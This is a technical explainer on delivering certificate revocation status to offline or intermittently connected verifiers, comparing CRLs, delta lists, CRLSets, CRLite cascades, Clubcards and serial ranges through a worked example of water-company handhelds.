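# Distributing revocation status to offline and intermittently connected devices

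## Why a revoked key keeps working until the verifier hears of it

Digital certificates identify websites, people, vehicles, electricity meters and the chips inside computers. The certificate authority (CA) that signs a certificate can revoke it before its expiry date, most urgently when someone has stolen the matching private key. Revoking it takes only a moment, but the machines that check the certificate keep accepting it until they receive notice of the revocation, which can take weeks for a device that seldom connects to a network. Sometimes the notice never arrives, and the certificate works until it expires.

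### Keys, certificates and a theft

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys. The owner of a pair keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone who has the public key can check the signatures. The public key alone doesn't identify its owner, so a CA signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a named site, person or device between two dates. The holder is the party that presents the certificate and uses the private key, and the verifier is the party that checks the certificate and decides whether to accept it.

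To check the CA's signature, the verifier needs the CA's public key. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, describes how a verifier starts with only a few CA keys it can rely on and reaches all others through a chain. A root CA signs the certificate of a subordinate CA, and the subordinate CA signs the holder's certificate.

Suppose a water company gives its technicians handheld units that open and close valves at remote pumping stations. Each handheld contains a private key and a certificate from the company's CA. The controller at each station is the verifier and stores the root CA's public key. It sends the handheld a random number to sign, and carries out commands if the signature matches the public key in an unexpired certificate. A thief copies the private key from one handheld and puts the unit back in its van. Certificates are public,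 so the thief has the certificate too, and the thief's copy passes every check the controller performs.

The handheld could also contain an attestation key, which sits in a chip and signs reports identifying the chip and its firmware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a framework for such reports from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, says that the manufacturer usually vouches for the chip. It divides the checking between a verifier, which appraises the report, and a "relying party", which acts on the result, though one machine may do both. A thief who has copied an attestation key can use any machine to sign a report claiming healthy firmware. If the manufacturer revokes that key, it must notify everyone who checks the reports, which is the same problem the water company has.

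### Expiry travels with the certificate and revocation does not

A certificate's expiry date is part of its signed contents, so a verifier can check it without contacting anyone. As Cooper points out, certificates can also pass through untrusted servers and sit in unsecured storage without harm. The pumping station needs a clock to check the date, but not a connection.

Revoking a certificate does not change it. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an explainer from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, stresses that the CA issues no altered copy. The CA adds the certificate's serial number to a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed and dated list of revoked certificates, and that entry is the only record of the revocation. The thief's copy stays the same, bit for bit, so the controller has to learn of the revocation from something other than the certificate.

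Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, trace the difficulty to logic. A valid certificate can become invalid as time passes, so to conclude "not revoked" a verifier needs information that is both complete and current. No distributed system can give everyone absolutely current information, and the best it can deliver is recent information. They turn this into a rule for acceptance. Let *u* be the time of use, and let *f* be the "fresh time", the latest moment at which the verifier has proof that the issuer still stood by the certificate. Let *d* be the greatest age of proof that the verifier tolerates. The verifier should accept only if *u* lies between the certificate's two dates and

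*f* ≥ *u* − *d*.

A certificate's fresh time, *f*, is its issue date unless the verifier has later evidence, such as a newer revocation list, which moves *f* forward. The longest allowed gap between *f* and the time of use, *u*, is *d*. An infinite *d* amounts to ignoring revocation. A small *d* lowers the risk but requires more communication, so Li and Feigenbaum treat it as a policy to set for each application. While a device is disconnected, *u* advances but *f* does not, so the gap grows.

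### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the theft of a key until a given verifier stops accepting it. Five delays make it up:

exposure window = time to detect the theft + time to decide + time to publish + remaining life of cached status + time to deliver

"Status" means any signed message about revocation. Such messages normally contain a "this update" date and a "next update" date, and a verifier may reuse its copy between the two. The fourth term arises because the verifier does not need to fetch another copy until the "next update" date. If the certificate expires before all five delays have passed, the window closes early.

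The rules for public websites provide realistic figures. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, agreed between certificate authorities and browser makers, require a CA to revoke within 24 hours of obtaining evidence of a compromised key, and to publish a new list within 24 hours of recording the revocation. APNIC reproduces a list from Let's Encrypt, the largest web CA, with nine days between its two dates. Suppose the water company's CA works at this pace, the company takes three days to notice commands no technician sent, and the station's controller holds a list the CA issued just before the revocation.

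| Delay | What happens | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The company notices the strange commands | 3 | 3 |
| Decide | The CA examines the evidence and revokes | 1 | 4 |
| Publish | The CA signs a list with the new entry | 1 | 5 |
| Cached status | The controller goes on using its old list | 8 | 13 |
| Deliver | The station's satellite link is down for a day | 1 | 14 |

The CA published the new list on its server on day 5, but this did not cancel the old one, and the controller did not request the new list until day 13. During the last day, the controller held an expired list and could not get another. A controller that refuses commands in that state (hard-fail) would have closed the window a day sooner than one that accepts them (soft-fail). Another station, with a working link and a list dated two days before the theft, would have fetched the replacement on day 7. The exposure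 window for a single revocation can therefore differ at every verifier.

A distribution scheme can shorten only the last three delays, which are publication, caching and delivery. Even if these took no time, the thief would still have four days. The main alternative to a list is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which returns a signed answer about one certificate. The CA/Browser Forum allows these answers to be valid for eight hours to ten days. Eight-hour answers would cut the caching delay in the example from eight days to a third of a day, and the total to a little over six days. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (Chuat, Abdou and colleagues, 2019) gives a worst case of four days when a website attaches its own OCSP answer, because answers typically last that long. That figure covers only caching, so the time to detect the theft and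 decide on it is extra.

A verifier that checks status online can still rely on old information. According to APNIC, an OCSP response is generally an extract from the CA's current revocation list and shows the status at the time of that list, and a sample response from Let's Encrypt was valid for seven days. In Cooper's description, by contrast, any online query reflects a compromise once the CA has accepted the report of it.

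None of these schemes can detect that a key has been stolen. Li and Feigenbaum observe that a thief may have a key long before anyone discovers the loss, and that even instant delivery of revocations to everyone would not help in the meantime. Short-lived certificates have the same problem if the CA keeps renewing them for the same key, because the renewed certificate is as public as the old one and the thief can use it as well as the owner can.

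### Which side is offline

People often speak of "offline" verification without specifying whether the holder, the verifier, or both lack a connection. The remedy depends on which of them is offline.

If the handheld has no signal but the pumping station has a working link, the controller can fetch a revocation list or check the certificate's status itself. The handheld's lack of signal then matters only if the scheme relies on the holder to bring a fresh status response or a renewed certificate. *ShadowPath* (2026), a study of privacy in credential checks, compares revocation schemes partly by whether the holder may be offline. One of them, UPPR, allows this by keeping a compressed set of revocation data at the verifier. A scheme labelled "offline" in such a comparison may still need to send updates to the verifier.

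In the reverse case, the station is in a valley with no link, but the technicians who visit it connect their handhelds at the depot every morning. The holder can then carry evidence that its credential is still valid. Slagell and Bonilla consider a soldier in this position in *PKI Scalability Issues*. A full revocation list can run to megabytes, too much for a smart card, but a short proof that the certificate was still good that day fits easily. *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026) likewise finds that offline verification works if the verifier already has the root key and the holder presents the rest of the material in a bundle. This is enough for a degree certificate that no one will ever revoke, but an authority may suspend a driving licence at any time, so the verifier also needs revocation information, which goes out of date.

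Attestation has the same division between offline and online checks. In what the IETF calls the passport model, a device sends its report to an appraisal service in advance, receives a signed result and shows it to the relying party, which does not need to contact anyone. In the background-check model, the device gives its report to the relying party, which must be connected at that moment to forward it to the service.

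When both devices are offline, as when two phones exchange digital cash in a place without signal, the decision depends on what each stored beforehand. *How to design a Public Key Infrastructure* (2024), a paper on central bank digital currencies, rules out both CRLs and OCSP for offline payments because there is no internet connection. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) says a verifier can consult a cached CRL offline, though the information may not be current. These claims are compatible because a phone that cannot download a list at the moment of payment can still consult one it stored earlier, if it has room for the list and the payee accepts the list's age.

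### Absent news and withheld news

Suppose the controller in the valley holds a list dated day 4, and the handheld's serial number is not on it. The CA may have revoked nothing since then, or it may have revoked the handheld's certificate in a later list that never arrived. The controller cannot distinguish these cases because its memory has the same contents in both. It also cannot distinguish a list lost to a broken antenna from one that someone blocked.

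Signatures limit what someone blocking revocation news can do. Slagell and Bonilla consider a dishonest directory, the server from which verifiers download revocation lists. The directory cannot remove a single entry, because the CA's signature covers the whole list, but it can send an old list or fail to reply. An old list remains valid until its "next update" date, so with the nine-day lists in the example, a blocker who sends one can go unnoticed for up to nine days. After that date, the verifier can tell that an update is missing, but not why.

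Designs that send out individual revocation notices lack even this protection. Li and Feigenbaum warn that if a notice fails to reach a verifier, the verifier may accept the revoked certificate as valid. Notices have no due date that would show the verifier one is missing. In *Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for trust between machines without central infrastructure, a revocation takes effect only if it is among the validated tokens that the evaluating device already has, so anyone who keeps the revocation from reaching the device keeps the older statement in force.

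Someone who has stolen a key benefits if the verifier doesn't learn that it has been revoked. So does anyone whose credential the issuer has withdrawn for cause, such as a dismissed technician or the operator of a machine whose attestation key the manufacturer has revoked. These people may well be able to block revocation information without breaking any cryptography. APNIC notes that an attacker on the network path can see an unencrypted OCSP query and block it. An operator who runs the network around the verifier can unplug a cable. If the verifier is already offline, the thief doesn't have to do anything.

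If the verifier demands recent proof that a certificate is still good, a thief who blocks the CA's messages can use the stolen key only until the last proof expires. For this to work, the verifier must reject certificates that arrive without proof. Chuat and colleagues point out that attached OCSP answers are ineffective unless the browser knows when to expect one, since an attacker with a revoked certificate can leave the answer out.

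### Three answers and who delivers them

A CA has three main ways to make a revocation take effect at a verifier. It can publish a list of all revoked certificates, which the verifier stores and checks. It can sign a short, dated statement of one certificate's status, which the verifier requests or the holder presents at the time of use. Or it can issue certificates that expire within days and refuse to renew one after a theft.

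Chuat and colleagues classify revocation schemes by who delivers the status. In client-driven schemes, the verifier fetches it. In server-driven schemes, the holder attaches it to the connection, which is called stapling. In vendor-driven schemes, the maker of the verifier's software includes revocations in its updates. In middlebox-driven schemes, a device on the network delivers them for many machines. RevCast, a middlebox-driven scheme, broadcasts revocations over FM radio. These categories don't match the three answers one to one, since a verifier can download a list or receive it in a software update, and an OCSP response can come from the CA or the holder. Short-lived certificates fit none of the four categories because they have no separate status to deliver.

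For a device that is often offline, the most important difference between these methods is who must connect and when. With lists, the verifier must receive an update during each list's lifetime, and the holder doesn't need to do anything. With a live query, the verifier must be online at the moment of use. With stapled answers and short-lived certificates, the verifier needs only a clock it can trust, but the holder must reach the CA, directly or through a relay, before the current answer or certificate expires. If a technician stays out of range longer than that, the station's controller will refuse their handheld even though it is genuine.

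## The case for giving every verifier the whole list: CRLs, CRLite and Clubcards

A pumping-station controller that holds the CA's complete revocation list can check any handheld's revocation status without contacting a server. One download covers every certificate the CA has issued, including those of handhelds that have never visited the station.

Checking a stored list is also private, because nobody outside the device sees the lookup. Gable (2022) points out in *A New Life for Certificate Revocation Lists* that OCSP requests reveal to a CA which websites a person visits, and that a CA could use them to track people, by choice or under legal compulsion.

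Revocation status is also harder to block when the verifier stores the whole list. An attacker has to block every update between the revocation and the use of the stolen key, rather than a single query to the CA at the time of use. In *CRLite*, Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues describe a laptop that downloads the day's revocations at home and then joins a hostile network in a coffee shop. An attacker there can block access to the CA's servers, but the laptop already has the revocation data. They argue that this makes hard-fail practical, because a server outage no longer leaves the browser without revocation status.

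A verifier that misses an update to the full list can still block every key revoked up to the date of its copy, and lacks only the newer revocations. The main obstacle to giving every verifier the full list has been its size.

### What a CRL contains

The format Cooper describes has three parts: the contents, the name of the signature algorithm, and the CA's signature over the contents. The table goes through the contents, using the list the water company's CA published on day 5 of the earlier example.

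| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The version of the format | 2 |
| Signature | The signing algorithm, which must match the one named outside the signed part | ECDSA with SHA-256 |
| Issuer | The body that signed the list | Water company CA |
| This update | The date of issue | Day 5 |
| Next update | The date by which the next list will appear | Day 14 |
| Revoked certificates | A serial number and revocation date for each, with optional extras such as a reason | 4F21, day 4, key compromise |
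| Authority key identifier | Which of the issuer's keys signed the list | The CA's current signing key |
| CRL number | A counter that rises with each new list | 212 |

The CA must publish its next list by the "next update" date, but may do so sooner. A verifier can compare CRL numbers to tell which of two lists is newer. If the CA has revoked nothing, it leaves out the "revoked certificates" field and signs the rest, so a controller can tell an empty list from a missing one. If a list has an extra field marked critical that a verifier cannot process, the verifier must not use that list to determine any certificate's status.

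Let's Encrypt had over 200 million active certificates in 2022, and Gable calculated that a list revoking all of them would exceed 8 GB, or about 40 bytes per certificate. Most real lists are short. Larisch and colleagues measured an average of 29 KB, though one of Apple's lists was over 76 MB. But a browser can encounter a certificate from any CA, so it would need all the lists. Mozilla's August 2025 post *CRLite*, about the system now in Firefox, reports about three thousand active lists totaling 300 MB.

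The lists also change quickly. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* reports that tens of thousands of certificates are added each day and a similar number drop off as they expire. Serving the lists is also expensive for the CA. The paper cites Cloudflare's estimate that one CA's bandwidth bill rose by $400,000 a month after Heartbleed, a 2014 software flaw that exposed many servers' private keys and led to mass revocations.

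### Sending changes or parts

To avoid sending the full list each time, a CA can publish a delta CRL, which contains only the changes since an earlier complete list, called the base. Under Cooper's rules, a verifier may combine a delta with a complete list that has the same issuer and covers the same certificates. The complete list's number must be at least the base's number and lower than the delta's.

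Suppose the water company's CA publishes complete list 212 and then deltas 213, 214 and 215, all with 212 as their base. A controller that stored list 212 and missed the next two deltas needs only delta 215, because each delta includes every change since the base. A controller whose latest list is 209 cannot use any of the deltas and must download a complete list. When a controller combines its stored list with a delta, the result takes the delta's number and dates, so it is as recent as the delta. To lift a suspension, the CA lists the certificate again in a delta, with a code indicating that verifiers should remove it from their stored lists.

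A CA can instead split its list into parts. Each part has a critical field, the issuing distribution point, that specifies what the part covers, such as CA certificates only, or certain reasons for revocation. Cooper's example puts key compromises in one list and routine revocations in another. If a verifier cannot interpret this field, it must either treat the status of any certificate missing from that part as unknown or find another list. Let's Encrypt divides its revocations into 128 parts of at most 70 MB each. Gable explains that a certificate stays in the same part as long as the number of parts does not change.

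Splitting the list helps a verifier that has the certificate and can download the matching part. A browser preparing to go offline cannot predict which certificates it will encounter, so it still needs all 128 parts. A closed fleet can benefit more. If the water company assigned handhelds to parts by district, each station could store only its own district's part, as long as technicians stayed in their own districts.

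Software may keep using an old list even after a new one arrives. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system for cutting compromised devices off a network, in which a FreeRADIUS login server regularly fetches the current CRL. FreeRADIUS reads the list into memory only when it starts. In lab tests, reloading its configuration did not refresh that copy, and the server would still accept a revoked certificate until someone restarted it. The system therefore restarts FreeRADIUS after each new list. If a verifier lacked this step, its exposure window would last beyond the delivery of the new list.

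### The subsets that browser makers send

Browser makers at first kept their lists small by leaving out most revocations. Google sends Chrome a file called a CRLSet. According to Chromium's project page, *CRLSets*, Google crawls the CAs' lists, fetching each at most once every few hours, and adds some of the revocations it finds to the file. Google uses CRLSets mainly to block certificates quickly in emergencies. It publishes the code that reads CRLSets but not the process that selects the entries.

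CRLSets have always included only a small share of revocations. Larisch and colleagues give figures for 2017, Schanck for 2024, and Mozilla for 2025.

| Date | Entries in the CRLSet | All known revocations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 14,436 | 12.7 million | 0.1% |
| October 2024 | 28,669 | 8.7 million | 0.3% |
| August 2025 | 35,000 | 4 million | 0.9% |

Much of the increase in the share since 2024 comes from the fall in total revocations.

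Mozilla introduced its own pushed list, OneCRL, in 2015. According to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, it contains every revoked CA certificate, plus a few exceptional entries that staff add by hand, usually after a security incident. Mozilla typically updates it once a month. OneCRL had only 357 entries in January 2017. That number isn't comparable with 12.7 million because the list mainly covers CA certificates, which are few and rarely revoked, and it offers almost no protection when a website's key is stolen.

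Adam Langley, a member of Chrome's security team, defended the selective approach on his blog ImperialViolet (2014). He wrote that Google had to limit the size of the file and that the vast majority of revocations happen for administrative reasons. For example, a site that changes hosting provider may revoke a certificate even though nobody has stolen the key, and leaving such revocations out of the file reduces security very little.

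Mozilla's developers disagreed. A 2020 post on Insufficient Coffee, a blog about Mozilla's work on revocation, argued that honouring only some revocations disregards the intentions of everyone who requested the others. It is also hard to identify which revocations matter. Mozilla's *Revocation Reason Codes for TLS Server Certificates* (2022) announced rules meant to make CAs use reason codes consistently enough for Firefox to rely on them. By 2025, Mozilla still found that about half of all revocations gave no reason and that the codes often did not indicate the security risk.

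Chrome's coverage of thefts has since improved. Schanck quotes a Chrome developer who said in July 2024 that Chrome should now block certificates revoked for key compromise within 24 to 48 hours. On 16 October 2024 he counted 28,575 revocations with that reason, close to the 28,669 entries in that day's CRLSet. This suggests CRLSets now consist mostly of key compromises, though Google's selection process remains private. Such a subset protects against thefts that the CA has labelled correctly. That may be enough for a company that runs its own CA and records its own reasons, but on the public web many thefts could be among the unlabelled half.

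### How a Bloom filter compresses a list

Larisch and colleagues proposed CRLite in 2017 to give browsers every revocation in a small file. A central server, called the aggregator, collects certificates and finds out which of them their CAs have revoked. Their prototype gathered 184 million certificates from scans of the internet and from Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of issued certificates. About 30 million were valid and unexpired. The aggregator downloaded 10,000 CRLs, which covered 18 million of these, and sent OCSP queries about the other 12 million, which took about 11 hours. It then sorted the certificates into revoked and good, built a compact file from the two groups, and signed and dated the file for browsers to download.

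The file uses Bloom filters. Each is a row of bits, all initially 0, with a few hash functions that map any item to positions in the row. The builder adds an item by setting the bits at its positions to 1. If a verifier looks up an item and finds a 0 at any of its positions, the item is definitely not in the filter.

Suppose the row has ten bits and the filter uses two hash functions. Revoked certificate A sets bits 2 and 7, and revoked certificate B sets bits 4 and 7. Good certificate C hashes to bits 2 and 5. Bit 5 is 0, so C is not in the filter. Good certificate D hashes to bits 2 and 4. A set bit 2 and B set bit 4, so D wrongly appears to be revoked, which is called a false positive. A larger filter produces fewer false positives. To hold *r* items with a false-positive rate of *p*, a Bloom filter needs about 1.44 × *r* × log₂(1/*p*) bits.

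False positives are a serious problem for an offline verifier because it cannot check online whether a match is real. According to slides from Insufficient Coffee (2022), Apple's system makes an OCSP request when a certificate matches its Bloom filter, and accepts the certificate if the request fails. An attacker can therefore defeat the check by blocking the request.

### How a cascade removes the errors

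CRLite's aggregator removes the false positives in advance by building a series of Bloom filters called a filter cascade. It has a list of all the good certificates, so it can look each one up in the first filter and record which match by mistake. It puts these in a second filter. Some revoked certificates will match the second filter by mistake, so the aggregator puts those in a third, and it continues until no errors remain.

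Suppose the water company has issued 1,000 certificates, of which 900 are good and 100 are revoked. Larisch and colleagues recommend a false-positive rate of *r*√*p*/*s* for the first level and *p*, about one half, for every later level, where *r* is the number of revoked certificates and *s* the number of good ones. The first level's rate is therefore 100 × 0.707/900, or about 7.9%.

| Level | Certificates added | Certificates tested | Mistaken matches | Size in bits |
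|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 revoked | 900 good | 71 good | 529 |
| 2 | 71 good | 100 revoked | 50 revoked | 102 |
| 3 | 50 revoked | 71 good | 35 good | 72 |
| 4 | 35 good | 50 revoked | 25 revoked | 51 |
| 5 | 25 revoked | 35 good | 18 good | 36 |
| Later levels | The remaining errors | | None at the end | 87 |

The cascade takes about 880 bits, or 110 bytes. A plain list with 40 bytes per entry would take about 4,000 bytes.

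To check a certificate, the controller tests it against each level in order until it fails to match one. The certificate is good if that level's number is odd and revoked if it is even. Most good certificates fail to match level 1, so the controller can accept them immediately. The 71 good certificates that match level 1 by mistake also match level 2, because the aggregator put them there. Any of them that doesn't match level 3 is good. A revoked certificate always matches level 1, and half the revoked certificates stop at level 2. A certificate that matches every level is revoked if the last level's number is odd and good if it is even.

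The cascade gives exact answers only for certificates that the aggregator included when building it. Suppose the CA issues a new handheld certificate the next day. That certificate has a 7.9% chance of matching level 1, and the later levels contain no correction for it. Overall, there is about a 5% chance that a controller will treat the new certificate as revoked. If the certificate is revoked, there is about a 95% chance that the controller will treat it as good. Only the aggregator needs a list of all certificates, but the verifier must be able to recognise certificates that the aggregator did not include.

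On the web, a complete list of certificates became possible only gradually. Ristić (2025), in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, notes that nobody could compile a full list of CRLs for public certificates before Certificate Transparency was more widely deployed in April 2018. Some CAs, including Let's Encrypt, published revocations only through OCSP, which Schanck says severely limited Mozilla's early version of CRLite. Apple and Mozilla then required all CAs to publish CRLs and disclose their addresses by October 2022. A company that runs its own CA does not have this problem because it has a record of every certificate it has issued.

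Larisch and colleagues' cascade for the web of January 2017 was 10 MB, with daily updates averaging 580 kB. Mozilla implemented the design soon afterwards, but the web kept growing. By mid-2024 an average cascade was about 18 MB and the daily updates were 800 kB, so a user would have downloaded about 26 MB every ten days. Schanck gives this as one reason Mozilla never turned CRLite on for everyone in that form.

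### Clubcards and the limit on compression

Any exact encoding of a set has a minimum average size if every set of the same size is equally likely. To record which *r* of *n* certificates are revoked, it must distinguish all the possible choices of *r* certificates, and that takes about

*n* × *H*(*r*/*n*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H*, the binary entropy, is zero if all the certificates have the same status and highest when half are revoked. For the water company, *H*(100/1,000) is 0.469, so the minimum is about 469 bits, and the 880-bit cascade is nearly twice that size.

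The Clubcard, Schanck's replacement for the cascade, comes much closer to this minimum. It uses Ribbon filters, which replace the Bloom filter's marked bits with a system of equations. A certificate's hash selects some positions in a table of bits. The builder fills in the table so that, for every revoked certificate, the selected positions contain an even number of 1s. An unrevoked certificate passes this test by chance about half the time, and with *k* tables it passes all *k* tests with probability about 1 in 2ᵏ. The selected positions all lie within a short stretch of the table (256 positions in Schanck's version), which makes the equations fast to solve. A Ribbon filter needs only slightly more than *k* bits per revoked certificate, while a Bloom filter with the same error rate needs 1.44*k*.

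A Clubcard also needs only two levels, following a construction that Mike Hamburg presented in 2022. The first is a Ribbon filter that matches all the revoked certificates and some good ones. The second stores about one bit for each matching certificate to show whether it is revoked. The water company would use *k* = 3, so the first level takes 300 bits and about 900/8, or 113, good certificates match it by mistake. The second level takes one bit for each of these and for each of the 100 revoked certificates, or 213 bits. With Schanck's 2% allowance for the equations, the total is about 523 bits, excluding fixed overheads.

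In November 2024 the web had over 900 million valid certificates and over 8 million revoked ones. With those round numbers, *r*/*n* is 0.0089 and *H* is 0.0733, so the supposed minimum for 900 million certificates is 66 million bits, or about 8.25 MB. Schanck's Clubcard encoded the real set in 6.7 MB, which is below that minimum and 54% smaller than a 2017-style cascade for the same data.

This is possible because the minimum applies only if every certificate is equally likely to be revoked, and some CAs revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others. A Clubcard groups the certificates by issuer and encodes each group separately. Suppose the water company's handhelds came from two suppliers, each with 500 certificates, and 90 of the revoked certificates were from one supplier and 10 from the other. The minimum for the two groups would be 500 × *H*(0.18) + 500 × *H*(0.02), or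 about 411 bits instead of 469. The file needs fewer bits because the uneven split makes revocations easier to predict. However, the file must also describe the groups, and if there are many small ones, their descriptions can use up the savings.

Real data from 31 October 2024 shows the same effect. For 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revocations, the minimum size without groups was 8.85 MB. Dividing the certificates by issuer reduced the minimum to 6.31 MB, and the actual Clubcard was 7.0 MB. Dividing them by both issuer and hour of expiry would have reduced the minimum to 5.17 MB. Grouping by expiry helps because CAs are most likely to revoke a certificate soon after issuing it, and certificates issued together tend to expire together.

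### Firefox since 2025

Mozilla tested the new version of CRLite in Firefox 135 and 136 and turned it on for all desktop users in Firefox 137, released in April 2025. Ristić suggests that the timing was related to Let's Encrypt's plan to end its OCSP service. CRLite reached Android phones in Firefox 145, according to Schanck in *Enable CRLite on mobile*. The same release brought Certificate Transparency to Android, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026).

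In August 2025 Firefox was updating its revocation data every 12 hours and downloading about 300 kB a day on average. It fetched a full snapshot of about 4 MB every 45 days and smaller updates in between. Downloading all the CRLs once a day would take a thousand times as much data. Mozilla also compares CRLite with Chrome's CRLSets, which were 600 kB, arrived daily and contained about 1% of revocations.

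Connections became faster too, because Firefox no longer had to wait for OCSP replies. As the share of checks using CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

CRLite handled 93% of revocation checks in Schanck's tests with users of Nightly, Firefox's experimental edition. Another 5% involved certificates that the downloaded files did not cover, probably new ones and those from private CAs. The remaining 2% came from users who had not downloaded any files. Firefox's installer did not include a Clubcard at the time, so a newly installed copy had no list until it connected.

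Sending updates more often keeps revocation data fresher but uses more bandwidth. Schanck estimated the bandwidth needed for several schedules using the web's data from late 2024, assuming that an update's size grows in proportion to the time it covers.

| Time between updates | Time between full snapshots | Download per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20 days | 493 kB |
| 12 hours | 45 days | 279 kB |
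| 24 hours | 90 days | 193 kB |
| 48 hours | 180 days | 150 kB |

Unlike a delta CRL, each of these updates covers only the changes since the previous update, so a device that seldom connects has to download all those it missed. Firefox's 2025 figures imply about 100 kB for each 12-hour update. A device offline for a month would need about 60 of them, or 6 MB, which is more than a full snapshot. A CA serving such devices could publish updates that each cover all changes since the last snapshot, as delta CRLs do, or publish snapshots more often.

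### The delay before a revocation reaches the list

Pushed lists can shorten the exposure window because the aggregator can collect a CA's new list without waiting for the old one to expire. In the earlier example, the station's controller kept using an old list for eight days. With 12-hour updates, that delay would be half a day at most, and the total window would fall from 14 days to about six and a half, plus the time the aggregator took to collect the CA's list.

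Any failure at the aggregator affects every verifier that depends on it. In June 2025, hanno reported in *Revoked certificates not added to CRLite* that Firefox still accepted a website's certificate two days after its CA had revoked it for key compromise. Schanck found that a bug had prevented the aggregator from taking in the lists of one CA, emSign. Mozilla fixed the bug within days. On its next run, the aggregator took in 24 of emSign's lists for the first time, so the gap had affected far more than one certificate and had probably lasted longer than two days. The failed downloads were in the aggregator's public log, but Mozilla fixed the problem only after an outsider reported it.

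Under Mozilla's 2020 design, according to Insufficient Coffee, the aggregator would exclude a CA from the filter if it stopped publishing its lists or the lists developed problems, until someone fixed the problem. The verifier can then tell that it has no data on that CA's certificates, which is safer than wrongly treating them as good. An offline verifier still has to decide whether to accept them.

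Discussing the emSign bug, Schanck described an attack that would be harder to notice, in which a dishonest CA could give the aggregator one list and everyone else another. In the long term, he wants outsiders to audit the files. Larisch and colleagues had proposed a way to do this in 2017. Their aggregator published a signed log containing all the CRLs and OCSP responses it had used, so that anyone could rebuild the filter and compare. The log was about 200 GB, and they expected researchers and companies, rather than ordinary users, to check it.

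### Revoking a range of serial numbers

The list can be simpler if certificates are numbered consecutively. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard, has each CA record its certificates in a numbered log and give each one a serial number that encodes its position. The verifier stores a list of revoked ranges and rejects any certificate whose number falls in one of them. Each range takes 16 bytes (two 64-bit numbers), however many certificates it covers. This also lets a verifier reject log entries whose contents the CA has refused to disclose.

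Ranges suit a faulty batch or a CA that has misbehaved after a certain date. They are less efficient for scattered key thefts, because each stolen key needs its own 16-byte range, while a Clubcard uses less than one byte per revocation. The draft presents the method as a complement to CRLs and OCSP, but Chopra and Rathi (2026) argue in *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* that it removes the need for external CRL and OCSP services inside a mobile operator's network. This is plausible for a cluster of 20 to 50 network functions under one operator, where even a separate range for every revoked certificate would fit in a kilobyte.

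### Mass revocations, old lists and small devices

Critics of full lists worry about mass revocations like those after Heartbleed. Schanck considers a CA with 180 million 90-day certificates, 0.1% of them revoked, which normally adds about 0.29 MB to a Clubcard. If the CA suddenly revoked a random half of its certificates, that would rise to 25.4 MB, because half is the hardest proportion to compress.

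He thinks it more likely that a CA would discover a fault affecting the 14 million certificates it issued in one week. At 40 bytes each, revoking them all would add 560 MB to the CA's plain CRLs. A Clubcard grouped by issuer would grow by about 10 MB. If it also grouped certificates by expiry date, every certificate in the affected groups would be revoked. Such groups take almost no space, so the CA's contribution would be 0.27 MB. If the CA revoked only half of that week's certificates, its contribution would be 2.24 MB. Mozilla said in 2025 that it was developing new groupings for mass revocations. Until a system has such groupings, a mass revocation makes its updates largest when verifiers most need them, and a station with a slow link may be unable to download them.

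Lists also go out of date while a device is disconnected. Supporters reply that the device misses only the latest revocations. Larisch and colleagues, for example, argue that if the servers hosting the filter were attacked, users would miss the updates from that period but keep all the earlier ones. This does not help the water company if a thief has just taken a key, because the old list does not include that key's revocation.

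Cascades and Clubcards also give unreliable answers about certificates newer than themselves, whereas a plain CRL still shows that a later certificate's serial number was absent on the CRL's date. Firefox therefore compares the time a certificate entered the Certificate Transparency logs with the period covered by the browser's Clubcard, and treats certificates outside that period as having no data. If Schanck's example CA issues two million certificates a day, a verifier offline for 30 days has no data on 60 million of the CA's 180 million certificates, or a third. If certificates lasted a year, the gap would be about a twelfth. Verifiers using this method therefore have to connect more often when certificates have shorter lives.

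Small devices may not have room for the list. *Atlas* (2026), a design for authenticating devices from different manufacturers, calls CRLs and OCSP impractical for the internet of things because of their size, update frequency and network requirements. It instead publishes a separate compressed filter for each manufacturer and stores the filters on gateways and central servers, which check the small devices' certificates as they connect. This works if every connection passes through a gateway, but it does not help two small devices that communicate directly.

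Storage is a smaller problem for most fleets than for the public web. Schanck tested Clubcards on a simulated set of one million certificates with 10,000 revoked. They averaged 11,122 bytes, against a theoretical minimum of 10,107. A plain CRL with 40 bytes per entry would take 400,000 bytes. Even for the public web, a Clubcard containing only the 28,575 key-compromise revocations of October 2024 took 85 kB, with daily updates of about 4 kB.

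A company that controls its own certificates can use an even simpler scheme, Let's Revoke, proposed by Smith, Dickenson and Seamons in 2020. It gives certificates consecutive revocation numbers and publishes a compressed row of bits, one per certificate. This took 12,790 bytes in Schanck's simulation. The scheme requires a new field in every certificate, which would be a major change for the web but a modest one for such a company. If the file states how many certificates it covers, a controller can also tell that a handheld with a higher number is newer than its list.

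## The case for a signed answer at each use: OCSP, stapling and proofs the holder carries

A pumping station checks only a few handhelds on any day, yet a full list gives it the status of all of them. The CA could instead sign a short, dated statement about a single certificate. The statement's size doesn't depend on how many certificates the CA revokes, so the CA can replace it every few hours or sign a new one on request. If the holder has to present the statement, the holder also has to fetch it, and the verifier needs no connection. A station that has never been online could then refuse a handheld whose certificate the CA revoked two days earlier, which it couldn't do with a stored list unless an update had reached it.

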